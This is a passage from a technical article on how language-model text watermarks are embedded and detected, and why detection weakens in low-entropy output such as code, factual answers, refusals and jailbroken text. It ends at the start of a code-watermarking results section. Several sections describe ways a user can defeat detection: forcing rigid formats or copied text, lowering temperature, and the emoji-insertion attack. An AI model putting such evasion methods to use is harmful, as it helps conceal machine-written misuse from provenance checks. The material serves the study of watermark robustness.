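# How well text watermarks can be detected in low-entropy, refused and jailbroken AI output

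## How text watermarks are written and read

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model produces. The company running the model uses a secret key to create the pattern during generation. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who holds the key can later test a passage for it. The pattern lies entirely in the choice between words that would work about equally well, so the text contains no hidden characters or labels.

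A provider can trace machine-written text without a watermark by keeping a copy of everything its model produces and searching the archive for a match, but this means storing every user's conversations. Another method is to train a classifier on the stylistic differences between human and machine prose. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, point out that such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and depend on differences that could shrink as models improve. A watermark needs neither an archive nor a machine-like style, but it does need the model to have some freedom in its choice of words, which is often very limited.

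### Tokens, sampling and entropy

Language models write in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 50,000 entries or several times that many. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

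Two prompts from Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (2026) show how different these distributions can be. After "The capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability falls on "Berlin", say 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on "Munich". After "The weather today is cold and", several words fit, and in Raschka's illustration "grey" gets 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05.

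Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. The formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and changes the sign. For the weather prompt this gives 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.41 + 0.22, or about 1.65 bits, where one bit is the randomness in a fair coin toss. For the Berlin prompt it gives about 0.08 bits, a twentieth as much. A token that was almost certain before the draw, such as "Berlin", is called forced, and one like "grey" is called free. Low-entropy text consists mostly of forced tokens.

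Entropy depends on the software's settings as well as the prompt. The software divides all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, "grey" rises from 50% to 68% and the entropy of the weather step falls from 1.65 to 1.17 bits. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so no randomness is left. Top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most likely tokens, also reduces entropy. According to Dathathri and colleagues, training a model on human ratings can reduce it too, and larger or more advanced models tend to have lower entropy to begin with.

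### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that tilts the probabilities slightly towards a secret selection of tokens. It works as follows at each step:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random but comes out the same every time. In the private version, the function also takes a secret key and can take several previous tokens.
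3. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The parameter γ (gamma) is the green share, for instance one half.
4. The software adds a constant δ (delta), the boost, to the logit of every green token.
5. The softmax converts the altered logits into probabilities, and the software samples from those.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight relative to the red tokens by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2, the value Kirchenbauer and colleagues use in many of their experiments. Suppose "overcast" and "gloomy" are green at the weather step and the other two words are red. The boost raises the green pair's combined probability from 0.45 to 0.86. If "Munich" is green and "Berlin" is red, the boost raises "Munich" only from 0.01 to 0.07, and the model still writes "Berlin" 93% of the time. If "Berlin" had started at 0.9999,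 its probability would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The boost therefore has a strong effect on free tokens and very little on forced ones, as its designers intended.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" first describes a harsher rule, under which the model never writes a red token. But "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and "Obama" will sometimes be red. The ban would then push the model into writing something wrong.

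### The Gumbel and tournament schemes

Sampling-based watermarks change only the source of randomness, not the model's probabilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the first of the two main schemes while on leave at OpenAI. He outlined it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022 and gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

For each candidate token i, a function of the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself produces a pseudorandom number r_i between 0 and 1, which nobody can tell from a random one without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the numbers for the weather step are 0.40 for "grey", 0.90 for "overcast", 0.70 for "gloomy" and 0.95 for "cloudy". Raised to the powers 2, 3.33, 6.67 and 20, they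 become 0.16, 0.70, 0.09 and 0.36, so the output is "overcast". "Cloudy" had the highest number, but the model gave it too low a probability for it to be picked. The scheme is named after the Gumbel distribution because of an equivalent version, set out in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026), in which the software adds noise from that distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

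The chosen word tends to have a high r, and that tendency is the watermark. It nearly disappears at the Berlin step. Even if "Berlin" has an r of only 0.40, "Munich" would need an r above 0.99 to be chosen instead. Because "Berlin" is chosen almost regardless of its r, that r carries almost no information about whether the watermark was on.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, uses a knockout tournament instead. It hashes the key and the previous four tokens to get a seed, which each of several functions (g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on) uses to assign a 0 or a 1 to every token. With three functions, the software draws 2³ = 8 tokens from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. The token with the higher g₁ value in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. The second round uses g₂ and the final uses g₃.

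Raschka works through one such tournament. "Grey" has the values 1, 0, 1, "overcast" has 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" has 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" has 1, 0, 0. The eight draws form the pairs cloudy–grey, overcast–grey, gloomy–overcast and grey–grey. "Cloudy", "grey", "overcast" and "grey" win the first round, with "cloudy" and "overcast" winning by tie-break. In the second round, "grey" beats "cloudy" by tie-break, and "overcast" beats the other "grey" because its second value, g₂, is higher. "Grey" wins the final because its third value is 1. Two of its three values are 1s, above the average of 1.5.

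Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds rather than three. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion entrants, but an equivalent calculation can adjust the probabilities directly, layer by layer. More layers give more evidence per token, up to a point, because each layer uses up some of the available entropy and later layers add less. Extra layers don't help at the Berlin step. With eight entrants, there is a 92% chance that all of them are "Berlin", in which case the g-values have no effect on which token is chosen.

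SynthID-Text runs in Google's Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version of it for Claude models. Aaronson reports in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed the Gumbel scheme, partly because it feared customers would dislike watermarking and leave.

### What "distortion-free" means

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if each token's probability, averaged over all the random numbers that the key could have produced, is exactly the probability that the model gave it. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) proves this for the Gumbel rule. The green-list scheme is not distortion-free, because it lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.99 to 0.977 when averaged over all the ways of colouring the two words.

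The Gumbel rule preserves the model's distribution only when averaged over keys. Under one fixed key, it returns the same token every time the same context comes up. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) argues for the name "marginally distortion-free" because the model under any particular key behaves differently from the original. The main difference is a loss of variety. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) find that schemes which preserve the distribution only on average keep quality high but have very low diversity, and that the optimal ones always answer a given prompt with the same text.

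Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several strengths of non-distortion. The weakest covers a single token, and a tournament with two entrants per match satisfies it. A stronger version covers a whole response. SynthID-Text achieves this by leaving a token unwatermarked if the same sequence of four preceding tokens has already occurred in that response, which can make the watermark somewhat harder to detect. SynthID-Text also has a deliberately distorting setting, with more than two entrants per match, for uses where a strong signal matters more than quality.

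A distortion-free scheme cannot make an unlikely word more likely on average, so it has no way to mark a forced token in low-entropy text. Lattimore describes the extreme case, in which the model is certain of every token and no distortion-free watermark is possible.

### The detector and its two error rates

The detectors for all three schemes need only the text and the key, not the model or the prompt, so they take little compute to run. Each detector recomputes the key-derived value of each token, combines the values into a score and compares the score with a threshold.

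For the green-list scheme the score is a z-score, which says how many standard deviations the green count lies above its expected value. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues with γ = 0.25, a watermarked passage of 36 tokens contained 28 green tokens. Ordinary text of that length should contain about 9, so z is above 7. Aaronson's Gumbel detector sums log(1/(1 − r)) over all tokens, and the basic SynthID-Text detector averages the g-values over all tokens and layers.

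Each score has a p-value, which is the probability that text written without any connection to the key would score at least that high. In the 36-token example, it is about 6 in 100 trillion. A p-value is not the probability that a human wrote the text, which also depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts tested.

The false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, depends only on the threshold, because the token colours in a text written without access to the key are effectively random, whatever the kind of text. A threshold of z = 4 gives a rate of about 3 in 100,000, so a scan of a million human texts should produce around 30 false alarms. An operator who finds that too many can raise the threshold before scanning any texts.

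This calculation assumes that each token is an independent toss, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name twenty times gets twenty green tokens from one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated sequence only once. With that precaution, the calculated false positive rate seems reliable, and their published error tables show no false positives.

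The detection rate, the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags, does depend on the text. The following figures come from applying each scheme's rule to the two example distributions and averaging over all the values that the key could produce.

| Average per token | Unwatermarked | Weather step (1.65 bits) | Berlin step (0.08 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2): share of green tokens | 50% | 77% | 52% |
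| Gumbel: log(1/(1 − r)) | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.05 |
| Tournament, first layer only: share of tokens with value 1 | 50% | 66% | 50.5% |

The rows do not rank the schemes, because a stronger boost or more layers would change the values. The important difference is between the columns. If a 200-token text consisted only of open steps like the weather one, the green-list detector's average z-score would be 7.8, compared with 0.5 if every step were nearly forced, like the Berlin one. Reaching an average score of 4 would take about 53 tokens of the open kind or some 13,800 of the nearly forced kind.

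Real text mixes open and forced tokens, and the forced ones can lower the detection score. Sixty open tokens alone give an average z of about 4.2. Adding 240 nearly forced tokens lowers the average to 2.4, because the formula counts every token in T whether or not the watermark could affect it. Entropy-weighted detection is meant to correct this by giving open tokens more influence on the score than forced ones.

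The experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues fit the arithmetic. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue about 500 news texts for 200 tokens each with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At the threshold of 4, the detector flagged 98.4% of the continuations, and all the misses came from the quarter with the lowest entropy. Under identical settings, a passage about the Bee Gees scored 12.7, while an interview that the model reproduced almost word for word from a human source scored −1.1. Halving the boost to δ = 1 lowered the overall detection rate to 76.7%.

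News prose from a small 2022 model is a favourable case, so 98.4% is best read as a figure for that material only. An operator can choose γ, δ, the threshold and the minimum length, but cannot control how many free tokens a user's request will leave. The abandoned hard rule avoids this problem by making every token green. The z-score then equals √T, so any text of 16 tokens or more reaches the threshold regardless of entropy, but the model can no longer write "Barack Obama" reliably.

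A provenance guarantee, a watermark's promise about a text's origin, therefore has two parts, which cryptographers treat as separate properties. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) calls them soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the detector almost never flags a text written independently of the key, whatever that text is. Completeness means that the detector recognises the model's own output. Completeness is weaker because it applies only to some outputs. In the version that *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) takes from earlier work by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, the output must contain a stretch with enough entropy for its length, where entropy here measures how improbable the model's actual words were.

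A high score is strong evidence that the model had a part in the text, though Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cautions that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A low score may mean that a person or another model wrote the passage, or that the model being tested for wrote it but had few choices to make. Lattimore's detector therefore has only two outputs, "watermarked" and "unknown".

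### The misuse reasons and the kinds of output to compare

People who argue for watermarks usually point to misuse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues list social engineering (such as phishing), election manipulation by automated accounts, fake news, and cheating on essays and coding assignments. Aaronson's examples were plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda, personalised spam, and imitating someone's writing style to incriminate them. He observed that most of the harmful uses he could think of require hiding the model's involvement, so a watermark would work against most of them at once. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raised a more serious case, in which police have a letter that helped a terrorist attack and want to know which company's model produced it. Aaronson thought that, for crimes, investigators might have to rely on the provider's logs.

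These cases differ in how much room the text leaves for a watermark. A term paper is close to the best case because it is long and mostly free prose. A coding assignment has to compile, which restricts what the model can write. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than some other kinds of text, and that factual passages do too. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". Aaronson's example of a nearly hopeless case was a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where at most the spacing and formatting leave any room.

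The comparison therefore has to cover several generation regimes, meaning kinds of output together with the settings that produce them. Ordinary prose is the baseline. The others are computer code, factual answers, formulaic or copied text, and two that result from safety training, refusals and jailbroken output. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, often briefly and in stock phrases. Jailbroken output is text that the model was trained to refuse to write, but wrote anyway because a user built a prompt to get around that training. Many of the gravest misuse cases would involve jailbroken output. A low temperature setting can remove most of the free tokens in any of these regimes.

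## What theory says about entropy and detection

A detector can find a watermark only where the key changed what the model wrote. If a prompt has a single possible answer, the key changes nothing, and any detector that flags the model's answer will also flag the same words typed by a person.

A detector with a low false positive rate can rarely detect a watermark when the model has only a few possible replies. Suppose a model has 16 possible replies, and the detector keeps its false positive rate at 3 in 100,000 for any given text. Under a randomly chosen key, each reply has at most that chance of passing the test. The model must send one of the 16, so the chance that its reply passes is at most 16 times as large, or about 1 in 2,000. This limit applies to every watermark, distorting or not, because the calculation does not depend on how the scheme picks the reply. A detection rate of 95%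 at the same false positive rate would require about 32,000 possible replies, or 15 bits of entropy if all are equally likely.

Lattimore proves a more general limit for distortion-free schemes. The evidence in a token is the statistical dependence between that token and the key's random numbers. Information theory measures this dependence as mutual information, which can never exceed the entropy of the token. It follows that a detector whose two error rates are both at most ε needs at least

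n ≥ ln(1/(4ε)) / H

tokens, where H is the average entropy per token in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). For error rates of 3 in 100,000, the minimum is 8 tokens if every step is like the weather prompt and about 160 if every step is like the Berlin prompt. As H approaches zero, the minimum grows without limit.

According to *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, 2026), the evidence a distortion-free scheme gets from a single token is at most the entropy it removes from the choice of that token. The Gumbel rule removes all of it, since the key and the context together fix the token. A scheme that leaves some randomness, so that one prompt can produce different answers, gives up some evidence.

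Actual detectors need far more text than these minimums. Aaronson's sum test for the Gumbel scheme needs about 6,900 Berlin-like tokens before the average score is four standard deviations above chance, over forty times the minimum. How much of that gap a detector can close depends on how the entropy is spread through the text and what information the detector has about it.

### Bounds for the green-list and Gumbel schemes

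For the green list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the spread of a next-token distribution with a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p / (1 + mp).

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the constant m depends on the green share γ and the boost δ. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76. The denominator shrinks large probabilities more than small ones, so S is lowest, at 1/(1 + m) = 0.57, when one token has all the probability, and close to 1 when thousands of tokens share it.

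Their theorem gives a minimum for the average number of green tokens in a watermarked text of T tokens. With these settings, the minimum is 0.88 × S × T, where S is averaged over the text. For a completely forced text, this is half of T, the number expected by chance. The weather step has S = 0.79, so its minimum average green share is about 70%, while the true average is 77%. For the Berlin step, the minimum is 50.6% and the true average is 52%.

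The news texts from OPT-1.3B had an average S of 0.807. For that value, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200, and the detection threshold is about 128. From this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate a detection rate of 98.6%. The measured rate was 98.4%, but the close match is partly luck. The texts actually averaged 159.5 green tokens, and with that number the same calculation predicts only 5 misses in 10 million. The calculation assumes that every text has average entropy, so it leaves out the low-entropy texts that caused the misses. Predicting the detection rate for a kind of output requires knowing how many of its texts have very low entropy, as well as their average entropy.

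The matching result for the Gumbel scheme appears in the paper on Meta's first watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), *TextSeal*, which credits the proof to earlier work. If S_T is the detector's total score over T tokens, then for watermarked text

E(S_T) ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) H_T.

Unwatermarked text averages T, so the second term is the signal. The constant is about 0.645. The paper defines H_T, "the entropy of the completion", as −Σ p_t ln p_t, where p_t is the probability of the token the model chose at step t. This sum has one term per step, whereas Shannon entropy sums over the whole vocabulary at each step.

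The difference matters because −p ln p never exceeds 0.37 and falls back towards zero for improbable tokens, which carry the strongest signal. The proof also gives the exact average score for a chosen token, which is the harmonic number of 1/p. This score is 1 when p = 1, the same as for unwatermarked text, and rises to 1.5 when p = 1/2. At p = 1/20 it is 3.6, while the bound is only 1.1, so the bound is loose. The bound still holds if −p_t ln p_t is replaced with −ln p_t, whose average over the model's choices is the Shannon entropy. For the weather step, this stronger version gives a minimum average score of 1.74, compared with an exact value of 1.89.

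### When free tokens are rare

A simplified case shows how a mixture of free and forced tokens affects the length that a detector needs. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, free tokens come out green 75% of the time and forced tokens 50% of the time. If a share f of the T tokens is free, the average number of green tokens is 0.5T + 0.25fT. The excess over chance is 0.25fT. In unwatermarked text the count has a standard deviation of 0.5√T, so the average z-score is

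z = 0.5 f √T.

Reaching an average score of 4 takes 64/f² tokens, where f is the fraction of tokens that are free. If the detector could ignore the forced tokens, it would need 64 free ones, which a text of 64/f tokens contains.

| Share of free tokens | Length needed, counting every token | Length needed, counting only free tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 | 64 |
| 50% | 256 | 128 |
| 25% | 1,024 | 256 |
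| 10% | 6,400 | 640 |
| 5% | 25,600 | 1,280 |

At these lengths, only about half of watermarked texts pass the threshold of 4, because individual scores vary around the average. Detecting about 98% of them requires an average score of 6, so texts must be 2.25 times as long as the table lists. At 10% free tokens, the plain count then requires 14,400 tokens.

The middle column grows so fast because halving the share of free tokens halves the signal at a given length, and the text must then be four times as long to restore it.

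Lattimore considers text in which a share β of the steps are coin flips between two tokens and the rest are certain. His theorems imply that the length of text needed for detection grows as 1/β². No distortion-free scheme of the usual token-by-token kind can do better if the detector has no access to the model and cannot tell in advance which tokens are likely. If the detector can recognise the coin-flip steps, the required length grows only as roughly 1/β.

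### Weighting tokens by their entropy

Entropy-weighted detection tries to supply that knowledge by multiplying each token's score by a weight before adding up the scores. If the random variation is the same for every token, the best weight for a token is proportional to its average signal. In the worked example, free tokens would get a weight of 1 and forced tokens 0, which gives the right-hand column of the table.

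Weights that depend only on the text do not raise the false positive rate, though bad weights lower the detection rate. In text written without the key, such weights are independent of the key-derived scores, so the operator can calculate the correct threshold for any set of them.

TextSeal estimates the entropy at each position by running the finished text once through a second model, for instance a smaller one from the same family as the generator. It then sets the weight to

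w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in that text. Every token keeps at least a tenth of the maximum weight. With perfect entropy estimates, these weights would bring the required length in the 10% row of the table down to about 700 tokens, close to the ideal 640. Sander and colleagues report that weighting significantly outperforms unweighted detection in their tests.

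In practice, entropy estimates are imperfect, partly because the detector usually doesn't have the prompt. If a user pastes in an unpublished letter and asks the model to repeat it, the prompt determines nearly every token of the output. But when a second model estimates entropy from the letter alone, many of those tokens appear to have had plausible alternatives, so they get high weights even though they carry no signal. Lattimore leaves open how best to choose weights when the entropy is only an estimate.

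### Low entropy at every step

A text can also have a little entropy at every step, as if each were like the Berlin prompt. A better test can then help, even without access to a model. The evidence comes mostly from the rare, unlikely tokens. If the model writes "Munich" at a probability of 0.01, the key must have given "Munich" an r very close to 1. Aaronson's score, log(1/(1 − r)), averages 5.2 for such a token, against 1 per token in unwatermarked text. Lattimore's refined detector instead adds up 1/√(1 − r), with a cap on very large values. Before the cap, the same token averages about 18, against 2 per token in unwatermarked text.

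This change removes the square from the required text length. If the less likely of two tokens has probability β at every step, the length grows roughly as 1/β, compared with about 1/H² for Aaronson's test. The change does not help when a few choices between two equally likely tokens are scattered among tokens that are certain, because the token chosen in such a case has an average r of only 2/3, and the new score has no extreme values to detect. The new detector also has no proven practical advantage. In Lattimore's brief tests, it did better on artificial examples and slightly worse on real language.

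According to Lattimore, SynthID-Text's test has the same theoretical weakness as Aaronson's, because averaging g-values gives too little weight to rare extremes. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) redesigns the watermark itself for low-entropy predictions. It chooses the score, its distribution and the source of randomness together, and links the tokens to the key using optimal transport, a method for pairing two distributions as favourably as possible. HeavyWater draws its scores from a heavy-tailed distribution, for much the same reason as Lattimore's test, while SimplexWater builds them from an error-correcting code. Such designs can make better use of a token's entropy, but Lattimore's minimum still applies to them because they are distortion-free.

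Some recent designs produce less evidence at these steps. One is textGrain, a watermark that removes only a set fraction of each token's entropy. OpenAI uses it, according to *TextSeal2*. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) study text in which the most likely token always has probability 1 − Δ. For unedited text, the Gumbel scheme becomes detectable at lengths somewhat above 1/Δ with the right test, whereas textGrain in its basic form needs lengths above 1/Δ². At Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the Gumbel scheme needs hundreds of tokens and textGrain needs ten thousand or more. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the small internal table that textGrain uses for sampling, because a toy scheme that removes the same amount of entropy does not have this problem. Larger tables narrow the gap.

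### The cost of variety and speed

Providers also give up signal for reasons unrelated to the text. TextSeal picks one of two keys at random for each token to restore the variety that a plain Gumbel watermark lacks. The detector cannot determine which key produced a token, so it averages the two scores. That halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so detection requires twice as much text when the keys are split evenly. TextSeal2 avoids this loss by blending both keys into a single random value for each candidate token and then adding fresh noise for variety.

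Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, causes a larger loss of detection. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and replaces the first one it rejects. In the experiments of Sander and colleagues, replacements made up about a third of the text. Earlier schemes left them unmarked, marked them under another key or accepted fewer drafts. The experiments used 200-token answers to everyday questions from the model Qwen3.5-9B, with settings chosen to give every scheme the same variety. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, speculative decoding lowered the detection rate of SynthID-Text from 89% to 50% and of TextSeal from 81% to 71%. The rate for TextSeal2, which uses the leftover randomness from the draft to choose the replacement, fell from 91% to 89%. Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal2 and implemented the rival schemes themselves,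 but their results do show that a free token helps the detector only if the serving software marks it under a key that the detector can score at full strength.

### Undetectable watermarks

Providers use one key for a long time, which causes repetitions that an outsider can look for, even with a distortion-free scheme. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that detect common watermarks without the key by getting the model to produce low-entropy text.

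*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original. The paper's scheme adds no watermark until the text so far has passed an entropy threshold, then uses that text to seed the watermark for what follows. A passage with that much entropy will almost never occur twice, so the model does not noticeably reuse its random numbers. An answer that never reaches the threshold therefore carries no watermark.

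The guarantee depends on the empirical entropy of a passage, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the words it actually wrote. "Berlin" adds 0.01 bits and "Munich" would have added 6.6. As quoted in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, the detector recognises any stretch of ℓ tokens whose empirical entropy is at least

(8/ln 2) × λ × √ℓ,

except with negligible probability. Here λ is the security parameter, and a higher value demands smaller chances of failure.

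The required entropy grows more slowly than the length of the text, so a long enough passage will meet the requirement at any steady level of entropy. At h bits per token, the formula requires about 133 × (λ/h)² tokens. With λ = 20, that is about 53,000 tokens at one bit per token and over five million at a tenth of a bit. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so a real detector might need far fewer tokens. But in 2024, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* noted that the scheme had still not been tested experimentally and that slow generation might make it impractical.

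### One bit of entropy per token

The scheme of Christ and colleagues tolerates very low entropy, but only if large blocks of the text stay unchanged. Later undetectable schemes survive scattered changes by hiding a pseudorandom code in the text, a string of bits that looks random without the key but that the key's owner can recover even when many of the bits are wrong. But these schemes required a constant share of the tokens to have entropy of the order of log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and hardly any token in ordinary text has that much.

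Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduce this to one bit, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A constant share of the tokens in a long enough stretch must have had a probability of at most 1/2 when the model chose them. The rest can be completely forced. Their method works as follows at each step:

1. A secret hash function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary.
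2. The software draws two tokens independently from the model's distribution.
3. If the two have different bits, it writes the one whose bit matches the next bit of the code.
4. If they have the same bit, it writes either one at random.

Because the code bits look random, an observer without the key sees an ordinary draw from the model. For a token with at least one bit of entropy, the two draws differ at least half the time, and the hash function assigns different tokens different bits half the time. The scheme can therefore choose the bit in at least a quarter of cases. In the remaining cases the bit matches the code by chance half the time, so it matches in at least 5/8 of cases overall.

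If only a share f of the tokens has that much entropy, the guaranteed match rate over the whole text is 1/2 + f/8. At f = 0.1 this is 51.25%, so the code must be readable even with almost half of its bits wrong. Even a detector that knew the code and counted matches would need 256/f² tokens to reach an average z-score of 4, or 25,600 tokens at f = 0.1. The theorem shows that detection is possible at constant entropy, but only when the text is long enough.

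What the watermark survives depends on what the proof assumes.

| Changes to the text | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Random replacement of just under half the tokens | A standard problem in cryptography, learning parity with noise, is very hard to solve |
| The same, plus random deletion of any fixed share short of the whole | The above and a "natural" prompt, or else a kind of code that nobody has yet built |
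| A small share of edits that an attacker chooses freely | The newer and less tested "permuted codes" conjecture, with enough free tokens across the whole output |

A random replacement can be a synonym or a blacked-out word, but the choice may depend only on the token being replaced. Real paraphrasing also depends on the surrounding text. The last row covers a deliberate attacker, but the tolerable share of edits shrinks roughly as the fourth power of the share of free tokens. With 10% free tokens, the tolerable share is on the order of 1 in 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

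A "natural" prompt is one for which the errors in the code behave like independent coin tosses. Mazor and colleagues concede that this is rather unrealistic for language, where words come in set phrases. The condition also excludes prompts designed to defeat the watermark. In the emoji attack, the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The emojis add no entropy, and deleting them changes the positions the detector relies on. Schemes of this kind can easily resist the basic version, but it is less clear how they would handle emojis at random positions or in very large numbers.

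### Recognising the model and naming the user

An investigator may want to know which customer obtained a text as well as which model wrote it, so a provider could give each customer a separate key. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much text is needed to identify one key out of N.

In their scheme, each key determines one text for a given prompt. The chance that an innocent customer's key matches the suspect text equals the probability the model gives that text. The provider can therefore name a customer safely once the text is improbable enough. With N customers, this takes about ln(N)/h tokens, where h is the Shannon entropy per token in nats, plus a smaller number of tokens to keep false accusations rare.

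A more obvious analysis counts the tokens needed before no innocent key is likely to match, which gives ln(N)/r. Here r is the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σp², where Σp² is the probability that two independent draws agree. Rényi entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, and the ratio of Shannon to Rényi can grow without limit as one token dominates. Li and colleagues consider a source with two tokens at 90% and 10%, and about 4.3 billion users. The formula gives 68 tokens with Shannon entropy and 112 with Rényi entropy. For the Berlin step, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the results are about 400 and 1,100.

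The gap between the two entropies affects only how hard it is to identify which user generated a text, not how hard it is to detect that the text is machine-made. The smaller figure also applies only if the provider can reconstruct the model's exact probabilities, which requires the prompt, and if nobody has changed any tokens in the text. Even then, many schemes have a range of text lengths at which a detector can tell that a text is machine-made but no method can reliably identify the user.

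### What the theorems leave out

All of these results take the entropy of the text as given. Ma (2026) explains in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* that an operator can control false alarms without knowing the model's probabilities, but the detection rate depends on those probabilities, which vary with the prompt, the context and the temperature. The detection rate also depends on how the probability is distributed among tokens. In stored samples from two small open models, Ma found that the probability outside the leading token behaved as if it were concentrated on one or two alternatives, whereas the theory commonly assumes, for simplicity, that it is spread evenly over tens of thousands.

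Average entropy can also mislead. Li and colleagues describe a source that writes only zeros half the time and random bits otherwise. Its average entropy is half a bit per token, yet half of its texts are impossible to attribute at any length. A model that gives a fixed reply to some prompts and free prose to others is a milder case. No theorem gives the entropy of computer code, refusals or jailbroken output, so researchers have to measure it in experiments. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tested eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that the watermarks had trouble performing consistently across the levels.

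Short texts are a separate difficulty because many of the theorems describe what happens as length grows and omit constants that determine whether a watermark can be detected in a single email. The worked example gives a sense of scale. A 50-token message with a quarter of its tokens free has 12 or 13 free tokens. Even if the detector scored only those tokens, the average z-score would be about 1.8, which unwatermarked text reaches by chance around 4% of the time. A 200-token message would average 3.5, still below the threshold.

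The theorems also don't account for who controls the entropy. In misuse cases, it is often the person with a reason to avoid detection, who can reduce the entropy by asking for a rigid format or a copied passage, or by lowering the temperature where the provider allows it. Guarantees against edits don't cover these methods, because none of them involves editing the output. Those guarantees are also limited by an impossibility theorem for robust watermarks.

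Lattimore points out that a low detection score could show that a text is not watermarked if the model's output were known to have some minimum entropy. But a user who is free to choose the prompt can push the entropy below any such minimum.

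## Experiments on computer code

Most experiments on low-entropy output use computer code. Researchers can run a program to check whether a watermark has damaged it, and syntax forces many of the program's tokens. After "import numpy as", for example, the next token is almost always "np". *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy there at 0.048, slightly lower than at the Berlin step.

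The usual test uses HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems, or MBPP, a similar collection from which studies generally use 500. Each problem comes with a description, a human-written solution and a set of tests. A watermarked model writes programs from the descriptions. Researchers then report the detection rate, at a threshold that flags 1% or 5% of the human-written solutions, and the pass rate, which is the share of the model's programs that pass their tests.

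The two numbers should be read together, because a strong enough boost makes any program detectable if it no longer has to work. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the most likely token after "return" was "sum", which happened to be red. The boost led the model to write the green token "mean" instead, and the program failed.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

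Lee and colleagues' scheme, SWEET, changes both the generation and the detection of the green-list watermark. During generation, the software computes the entropy of each next-token distribution and boosts green-list tokens only where the entropy exceeds a set cut-off. The detector recomputes the entropies and calculates the usual z-score using only the tokens above the cut-off. Forced tokens therefore keep their original probabilities and are excluded from the score.

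Lee and colleagues tested SWEET on StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.2. Its programs averaged 59 tokens on HumanEval and 49 on MBPP. A stronger boost always makes the watermark easier to detect but leaves fewer working programs, so they looked for each scheme's best detection while allowing it to lose about a tenth of the pass rate. The table shows the results at a false positive rate below 5%, including results for DS-1000, a set of data science problems.

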